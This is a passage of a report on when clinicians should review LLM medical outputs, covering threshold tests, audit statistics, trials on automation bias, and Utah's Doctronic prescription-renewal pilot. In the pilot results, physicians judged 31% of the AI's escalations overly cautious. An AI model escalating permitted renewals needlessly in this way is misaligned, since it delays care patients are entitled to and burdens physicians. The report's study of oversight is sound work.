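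Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a safer method. The operator first chooses two numbers: the highest acceptable error rate among released answers, α, and the acceptable chance of approving a threshold that breaks this limit, δ. The operator then does the following:

1. Collect local cases for which clinicians have established the right answer.
2. Run the system on them and keep the n cases that the threshold would release.
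3. Count the wrong answers among them, k.
4. Calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly α.
5. Approve the threshold if this probability is no higher than δ.

The probability in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution:

P = Σ (n choose i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up for i = 0 to k

This is an *exact binomial test*. A small P means that so few errors would be unlikely if the threshold were unsafe.

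Suppose a clinic samples each answer five times and sets both α and δ at 5%. It has 300 cases with known answers:

| Release when | Released | Wrong | Observed error rate | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers match | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| At least four match | 250 | 9 | 3.6% | 19% |
| At least three match | 280 | 17 | 6.1% | Not tested |

Requiring all five answers to match passes, because its P of 2.6% is below 5%. Requiring only four to match does not pass, even though its observed error rate of 3.6% is below the limit. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 250 would contain nine or fewer errors about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that the threshold is safe. Even the strictest threshold passed narrowly, because with five errors instead of four, P would have been 6.2% and the clinic could not have approved it.

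Testing several thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. One remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With three thresholds, P must be at most 1.7%, so the threshold that requires all five answers to match would no longer pass.

The clinic can avoid this penalty with *fixed-sequence testing*, in which it sets the order of the thresholds before looking at the results, tests them one at a time and stops at the first failure. In the table, it would approve the strictest threshold and stop when the second failed. The method works best when the first threshold releases enough cases to test. In 15 of Syed and Yasaei's 18 runs, it would have stopped at the first threshold because that threshold silenced no alarms.

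Syed and Yasaei also show that considering too many options can make it harder to find one that passes. They tested 885 combinations of thresholds with a Bonferroni correction and a 5% limit. When they chose a combination on one set of alarms and tested it on another, it passed in only 1 of 15 runs. When they first used separate data to choose a smaller set of combinations, it passed in 8. Repeated sampling has an advantage here because five samples produce only a few possible thresholds.

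A test can fail because the clinic has too few cases or because the model makes too many errors, and more data can solve only the first problem. In the MedQA example, 10% of Qwen3-32B's unanimous answers were wrong, so a larger sample would only make it clearer that the system doesn't meet a 5% limit. The operator would need a better model, a better signal or more review.

The test also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten messages from the same patient provide less information than one message from each of ten patients, because an error in one of a patient's messages is likely to recur in the others. Lazem and Teahan therefore used only one decision per patient in their strictest test.

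### Why the threshold expires

A test result applies only to the model and the kind of patients in the sample. The votes recorded by Nguyen and colleagues show how much can change when the rule stays the same. In every row below, the system releases only unanimous answers, and the numbers are per 1,000 questions:

| Model and exam | Reviewed | Errors among reviewed | Errors released | Error rate among released |
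|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MedQA | 97 | 39 | 54 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 188 | 77 | 82 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 442 | 223 | 112 | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, VM14K | 206 | 116 | 191 | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, VM14K | 277 | 149 | 146 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, VM14K | 594 | 376 | 145 | 36% |

With Llama-3.3-70B, 6% of unanimous answers are wrong on MedQA, compared with 24% on the Vietnamese exam. The review load is twice as high on the Vietnamese exam, but the extra reviews don't offset the harder questions. On MedQA, replacing Llama-3.3-70B with Llama-3.1-8B raises the error rate among unanimous answers from 6% to 20% and more than quadruples the number of reviews.

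Smaller changes in the data can have less effect. *CARE* (2026) tested thresholds that limit omissions in AI summaries of medical documents, setting each threshold on one dataset and applying it to another. The violation rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The original thresholds left a wide safety margin, which absorbed much of the change. However, the formal guarantee did not hold for any of the transfers, and the paper recommends resetting the threshold for each new kind of document.

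An operator should repeat the test after a model update or a change to the prompt, the temperature or the number of answers sampled, since any of these can change how often the answers match. A new clinic, a new language or a seasonal change in illnesses can also invalidate the old result. But repeating the test on new samples until one passes would defeat its purpose, because even an unsafe threshold will eventually pass by chance.

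### Auditing the answers that go out

A random audit is the only part of the combined rule that checks cases with no warning sign. It is mainly used to measure the error rate, since it can catch only a small share of the errors. In the MedQA example, a 5% audit of the 812 unanimous answers would cover about 41 and find about four of the 82 errors.

Even this small audit would very likely reveal a 10% error rate, because the chance of finding no errors in 41 answers would be only about 1%. If the true error rate were 0.5%, however, the audit would find no errors 81% of the time, so a clean result would be only weak evidence against rare errors.

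The *rule of three* gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after an audit finds no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the operator finds the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so:

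r ≈ 3/n

With no errors in 250 audited cases, r is 3/250, or about 1.2% (the exact formula gives 1.19%). About 120 of every 10,000 released answers could therefore still be wrong. The first phase of the Utah prescription programme covers 250 patients, so finding no errors there would not rule out an error rate of about 1%.

The same formula shows how many cases an operator needs:

| Highest error rate to rule out | Audited cases needed, with no errors |
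|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

If the audit finds one error in 250 cases, the highest plausible rate rises from 1.2% to 1.9%.

These limits apply to the average across all audited cases. If only 10 of the 250 cases were emergencies, finding no errors among those 10 would still allow an emergency error rate of up to 26%. An operator who wants to know how the system handles emergencies needs to audit more of them than a simple random sample would include, and can do so by drawing a separate random sample from each severity group.

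The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If auditors recognise only three-quarters of errors, a clean audit of 250 cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.6%, not 1.2%. The audit sample must also be random. If clinicians choose which released answers to check, they will probably pick ones that look suspicious, and the result will not show how often the ordinary-looking answers are wrong.

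## Do clinicians catch the errors sent to them?

Clinicians catch some of an LLM's errors but accept many others, even after training in how LLMs make mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from trials that used written cases, and in some of them researchers planted the errors. None of these trials used disagreement among a model's answers to choose which cases clinicians reviewed, so they test the proposed review rule only indirectly.

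### Planted errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences measured it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's (GPT-4o) recommendations. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six vignettes. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

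Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The trial's registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. Participants named three possible diagnoses and earned one point for each plausible one. They earned one or two more points for findings that supported a diagnosis, and the same for findings that opposed it, depending on whether the answer was partly or fully correct. The final diagnosis and the suggested next steps also earned one or two points. The researchers converted the total into a percentage:

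| Measure | Original advice | Planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If these averages cover all six vignettes, as the registration implies, they understate the loss on the three with planted errors. That loss was about 28 points per vignette if both groups did equally well on the other three. The comparison group had better advice on the same three vignettes, and no group worked without AI, so the loss combines the harm of bad advice with the missed benefit of good advice.

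The vignettes were fictional, so a physician who doubted the advice could not examine the patient. The planted errors may also have been easier or harder to spot than the ones GPT-4o makes by itself. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, far more than a clinician would see in most uses of an LLM. But that share is close to what a reviewer would see under an agreement rule, since 41% of the split-vote answers in the previous section's MedQA example were wrong.

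Experience seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. In a mammography study described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

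### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Under the proposed rule, a reviewer would know that the model's answers had disagreed. The closest test of such a warning is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), in which 72 AI-trained physicians received six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the vignettes contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations, while the other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, plus a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

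The registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the light works:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The program averages the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 85% and the three models gave ratings of 95%, 80% and 50%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

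Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure combines vignettes with wrong and right advice, so it doesn't show how the warnings affected each type. About the same overall gain could come from a 15-point gain on the flawed vignettes and no change on the others, or from a 20-point gain on the flawed ones and a 5-point loss on the others because the warnings made physicians reject good advice. The overall gain shows only that any such loss was smaller than the benefit.

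The signal may also work less well on errors that a model makes by itself. GPT-5.1 was rating recommendations that the researchers had altered, so it was not especially likely to favour the planted errors. If ChatGPT had made a mistake because of its training, GPT-5.1 would probably have rated that mistake highly, and the other two models might have made it too. The trial also combined the benchmark figure with the coloured light, so it can't show which one helped.

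### Why other trials show gains

Physicians often do much better with an LLM than without one. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan worked through up to six vignettes after training in LLM use. Those with access to an LLM scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial of 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, also found that access to GPT-4o improved performance on vignettes.

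Earlier results were weaker. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, summarises two trials with GPT-4. In Goh and colleagues (2024), which tested 50 physicians, median diagnostic reasoning scores were almost the same with GPT-4 (76%) as without it (74%). In the other, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five vignettes. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

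These gains are compatible with the harm from planted errors, because the models in these trials usually gave good advice. In the trial of 58 physicians, the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. A physician who copied every answer would have beaten the average participant, so a high score in that trial does not show that a physician can catch errors. However, Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that the physicians with the LLM outperformed it in about a third of cases.

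A review queue would contain a different mix of cases, with a higher share of model errors. A clinician who usually follows the model will do well if it is right 90% of the time. But if an agreement rule selects cases where the model is right only 59% of the time, a clinician who still usually follows it will miss most of the errors the review was supposed to catch.

### Filtering advice in working clinics

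In two clinics in Nigeria, health workers were barely better than chance at choosing which LLM advice to follow. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas, who saw 660 patients. The workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received LLM feedback and could then revise the plan. A physician examined and treated the same patient separately, then rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

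The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. On tests and prescriptions, these were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. The workers followed about a third of them, and were only slightly more likely to follow the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant.

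The workers nevertheless reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an exercise with 185 medical students. An AI chatbot made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so these ratings did not distinguish help from harm. An operator therefore can't judge a review process by asking the reviewers whether it works.

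Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), ran a trial with 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who are mid-level practitioners. GPT-4o read their notes during consultations and raised a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful. Experts later reviewed 1,000 of these alerts:

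| Experts' review of 1,000 red alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| Advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Clinician's decision to follow or not was unjustified | 716 |

More than nine in ten pieces of advice were sound, so in most of the unjustified decisions the clinician must have followed the advice less closely than they should have. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the LLM and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference was not significant. In this trial the model checked the clinician, whereas in manual review the clinician checks the model, but both arrangements depend on the clinician recognising which of two conflicting judgments is right.

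A third trial in real care found evidence that physicians did not copy an LLM's conclusions wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who had not, and a classifier could barely distinguish the two sets. The comparison did not test whether the physicians would have noticed a wrong assessment.

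### Are the uncertain cases hard for people too?

The most serious objection to reviewing low-agreement outputs is that the same cases may also be hard for clinicians. As the previous section showed, review prevents no errors if clinicians are wrong on these cases as often as the model is.

Some evidence supports the objection. In the German cancer imaging reports described earlier, the two human coders disagreed most about response to treatment, and the model was also much less accurate on those items. Reviewers can also perform worse than the model overall. Physicians working without AI did so in the comparison with MAI-DxO. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 study of prenatal diagnosis, an attending physician answered 80% of questions correctly, fewer than any of the three LLMs tested, while a chief physician did better than all three. The study included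 only one physician at each level, so it can't show how accurate attending or chief physicians typically are, but it illustrates how much can depend on the reviewer.

A clinician who is less accurate than the model overall can still be more accurate on the cases they review. Suppose a clinician would correctly answer 75% of all the questions in the MedQA example, compared with the model's 84%, but 65% of the split-vote questions, compared with the model's 59%. If this clinician reviewed the 188 split votes, about 66 errors would remain among them instead of 77. The unanimous answers, on which the model is more accurate than this clinician, would be released without review.

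To find out whether real clinicians fit this pattern, researchers would need them to answer cases without seeing the model's output, then compare their accuracy with the model's at each level of agreement. The closest available evidence compares people and models on cases with a misleading detail. Nadkarni and Omar, in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* (2026), gave 47 clinicians and medical students vignettes from 21 sets and tested 22 LLMs on the same sets. One vignette describes a 22-year-old with five days of fever, cough and muscle aches, most likely from an ordinary respiratory infection. Another version adds a recent trip to Nigeria, which brings malaria to mind. The task was to choose the single most probable diagnosis from four options:

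| Group | Right, no misleading detail | Right, with misleading detail | Chose the tempting answer, with detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and students | 86.3% | 54.6% | 27.8% |
| All 22 LLMs | 90.9% | 12.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 39.0% | 59.4% |

The misleading detail lowered people's accuracy too, but far less than the models'. This suggests that clinicians and LLMs make partly different errors, which makes review worthwhile. However, 12 of the 22 models chose the tempting answer more than 90% of the time. A panel of those models would usually have agreed on it, so an agreement rule would have released it without review. The clinicians' advantage was therefore greatest on a type of case that the rule would rarely send them.

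The answer key also rewards the most probable diagnosis rather than the safest plan. A clinician treating the traveller with a fever would want a malaria test even if a respiratory infection were more likely. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes. On a larger set of 100 cases with misleading details, the three strongest models' accuracy rose from 44.7% to 68.5% when they were told to give more weight to how common each disease is. A better prompt could therefore remove part of the difference.

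### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

A randomised trial found no overall benefit from asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer, although doing so should protect their independent judgment. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 US physicians up to six vignettes and a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

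Physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's answer. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of under about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so following it usually helped. When the AI is wrong, seeing its answer first could do more harm than seeing it second, because the physician starts from the wrong diagnosis.

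Among the physicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted it. An operator can see such changes only if the system records the physician's first judgment.

The order can also influence the AI. When the prompt already contained the physician's answers, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI's answers shifted towards the physician's even though its instructions were to analyse the case independently. An agreement rule avoids this problem because the system collects all its answers before a clinician sees the case.

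The Nigerian health workers also wrote their own plans before they read the LLM's feedback, but they still struggled to tell good advice from bad.

### Showing the reviewer the dissenting answers

A reviewer could see everything the model answered, such as pulmonary embolism in four runs and pneumonia in one, instead of only the most common answer. Everett and colleagues' system similarly showed where the physician and the AI disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Both groups had access to this comparison, so the trial can't show how much it contributed.

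A list of alternatives can have the opposite of the intended effect. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

| What the radiologist saw | Change in accuracy compared with working alone | Gave GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
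|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the reader stops considering others. Step-by-step reasoning may give the reader something specific to check.

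The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the percentages suggest. GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong in four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, but its top diagnosis was wrong in seven of the cases with a list, so the groups faced different errors. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The list also came from a single output, whereas dissenting votes come from separate runs and show the reviewer that the model is unstable on the case.

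Until someone tests a display of split votes, the more cautious design is to ask for the clinician's own diagnosis first, then show each competing answer with its reasoning and the finding that separates it from the others. These features come from different trials and might not work as well together as they do separately.

### A second reviewer, and enough time

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first misses, provided the two judge the case independently. Suppose each reviewer misses 25% of wrong answers, and the system holds an answer back if either objects. If their misses are independent, both miss about 6% of the errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the formula used earlier for two models gives about 14%. A second reviewer also doubles the reviewing time and leads to more rejections of right answers. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, independently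 of the other, the pair would reject 19%.

None of these trials compared one reviewer with two, but the Nigerian study shows that reviewers can differ sharply about the same case. Academic physicians also rated the care plans of 59 patients from written notes. These patients were chosen mainly because the on-site physician had given a high or changing estimate of harm. The academic physicians found errors 15.8 percentage points less often in the plans revised with the LLM. The on-site physicians, who had examined the patients, found them 3.6 points less often, which was not a significant difference. The academic physicians had more training, but the on-site physicians may have known things that the notes left out. A second reviewer who reads only the record may therefore offer a different opinion but still lack those facts.

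Reviewers also need enough time to disagree with the model. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a 2021 article, notes that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer to an algorithm more often when its output is hard to verify. Low-agreement cases are likely to be hard to verify, so reviewers with a long queue of them would face both risks.

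The planted-error trial allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, and physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues took about 11. At 11 minutes each, the 188 split votes in the MedQA example would take a clinician about 34 hours. Allowing two minutes per case would cut this to about six hours, but the operator would have no reason to expect clinicians to do even as well as they did in these trials. None of the trials varied the workload to find where performance starts to fall.

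Small obstacles can also discourage objections. The Nigerian health workers reported an error by the LLM in only 0.5% of visits, although more than half agreed at the end of the study that it sometimes made errors. Abaluck and colleagues think one reason may be that anyone who reported an error had to write an explanation. A review screen that lets a clinician approve an answer with one click but requires a form to reject it would create the same incentive not to object.

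## What human review do deployed systems and the law require?

Neither Utah's prescription programme nor the main US, EU and Chinese rules require a clinician to review an output because a model's repeated answers disagree. Utah sets the amount of review mainly by how far a pilot has progressed, while China requires a physician to sign every diagnosis and prescription. The Utah pilot is the most useful case because the state plans to reduce physician review in stages and has published its terms and early results.

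### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product. It signed an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The agreement, which the Utah Department of Commerce published, covers prescription renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

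A renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription label or the pill bottle.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests the patient should have had.
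4. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. The AI must also refer any case whose complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement doesn't specify them.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes this as referral when the system detects "clinical uncertainty". This is the closest the programme comes to the review rule discussed in earlier sections, but the agreement doesn't define uncertainty or explain how to measure it. It also provides for an LLM to judge every conversation, though that LLM may make the same mistakes as the first model.

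### What the review phases require

Under the signed agreement, physicians review renewals before release for the first 250 patients, after release for the next 1,000, and then in monthly samples of 5–10%. Other accounts differ. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, a law firm's note from January 2026, describes phase one as the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in phase two.

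The difference in phase two is large because a 10% sample would leave about 900 of every 1,000 renewals unchecked. The agreement is the better source because it binds the company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) also describes phase two as requiring clinician review soon after each prescription goes out.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally due to move beyond phase one after 250 prescriptions in total, although the agreement counts patients rather than prescriptions. Each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to phase two.

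The drug list in the agreement has nine classes. If each class is a group, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions, 250 per class, before the whole list can advance. The change matters most for small, risky groups. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots, so the first 250 prescriptions might have included very few for those drugs. Even 250 error-free reviews in that class would not rule out an error rate of about 1%.

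The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. Physicians had therefore reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot had not yet tested unreviewed predictions. Its first term ran until October 2026, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says any continuation requires a new decision.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah released results from the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%.

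A second physician then looked at the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of the AI's clinical escalations appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious. For every 100 requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 66 |
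| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated, physician agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated, physician thought it overcautious | 9 |

The 97% figure is higher partly because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could add approvals but not remove any. If a second physician had also checked the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the AI's recommendations (0.91 × 0.91).

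The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good results to reach the next phase. They could see the AI's recommendation, which exposed them to automation bias. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a fact it had failed to ask about.

The sample was also small. If the 97% came from 200 recommended renewals, for example, the true rate could plausibly be between about 94% and 99%. None of these percentages measures what happened to patients after they took the drugs.

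The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were right. The state has started an independent evaluation to validate the data. When Fierce Healthcare reported that this evaluation was under way, the available results still came from Doctronic's physicians.

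An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. When its AI and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Because physicians had to authorise every prescription, these results can't show how safe the AI would be without their review.

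Doctronic's pre-launch evidence is also limited. Its proposal cites a company study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But those patients were seeking care for a new problem, whereas a renewal depends on how a patient has responded to a drug over months or years.

### What the physician and the AI can't see

A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient picked up, but it may not show why a physician wanted to stop one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists facts that may be in a full medical record but missing from Surescripts, including recent kidney tests, a new pregnancy, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a hospital discharge note. A physician who reviews only the information the AI collected would lack the same facts, as would repeated runs of the AI.

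The office considered requiring access to the full record or a free video appointment with a clinician. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic must encourage patients to accept one of these options and record the reason if they decline. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude some of the people the pilot could help most, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults had no primary care provider.

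The office also argued that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to accept because the list includes metformin, for which the same memo says kidney tests are relevant, and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose physicians usually adjust using blood tests. The memo also proposes requiring a blood test for patients who take chlorthalidone, a diuretic also on the list.

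For higher-risk drugs, the office proposed rules based on possible harm. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask patients about signs of bleeding, recent or planned procedures and drugs such as ibuprofen. A "yes" to any question would send the case to a physician. Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days, and the AI would need current laboratory results before renewing a prescription.

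Like the severity step in the combined rule described earlier, these checks don't depend on whether the AI seems confident. The office has since removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. Its published summary of contract changes doesn't mention the blood thinner checks, though officials told the medical board they had clarified the process for certain drugs.

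### Access to medicine and the call for suspension

Utah and Doctronic argue that delayed renewals also harm patients. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), they said faster renewals could prevent missed doses and hospital visits and free clinicians for other work. According to the company's proposal, all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

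The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Only some of these deaths could involve a delayed renewal, since people also miss doses because of cost, side effects or forgetting. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, but his examples included patients who couldn't afford the drug. After three months, the pilot had not produced strong evidence of any benefit, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

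A stronger argument is that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. The office notes that clinicians may approve them from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But it accepts that this comparison has limits, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine them. A patient's recent history matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic's system handles.

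On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board said it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that without that judgment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

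The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it was already safe because a physician checked every renewal. That check addresses the concern about phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to later phases, in which the AI would send renewals before a physician saw them or without a physician seeing most of them. The state also promised to involve the board more closely, and a joint working group now discusses the pilots.

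Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, adds that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. Even a correct renewal could therefore cause a patient to miss a visit at which a physician would have found another illness. The article also criticised the lack of plans for independent evaluation or public results. Utah has since started an independent evaluation and published some results.

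### Stricter terms in Utah's newer pilots

Utah has continued to expand the programme. In October, Vaidya (2026) reported that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

Some newer agreements set clearer tests for reducing review. In the psychiatric drug pilot mentioned earlier, run by Legion Health, the system must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's agreement lists the rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's standard, though the two programmes cover different drugs and may count disagreements differently.

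A high pass mark can be hard to interpret if physicians often disagree. If two physicians would make the same decision in only 91% of cases, an AI that matched one of them 98% of the time would probably be copying that physician's habits or handling easier cases. The state would need to know how often the physicians agree on Legion's cases to interpret the 98% figure.

Legion's AI must also pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. These triggers apply regardless of how confident the AI is, but they work only if it asks the right questions and recognises the answers.

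The rules are stricter for pilot programs that start new treatment. Nolla Health's AI, for example, can diagnose mild acne and prescribe certain creams, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says two physicians must independently approve every prescription in the first stage. Doctronic's 97% figure required only one approval out of two.

These pilots need at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed mandatory referrals across hundreds of cases to reach the second stage, in which physicians review prescriptions weekly after they go out. In the third stage, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month. A serious adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

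### Clinician oversight elsewhere

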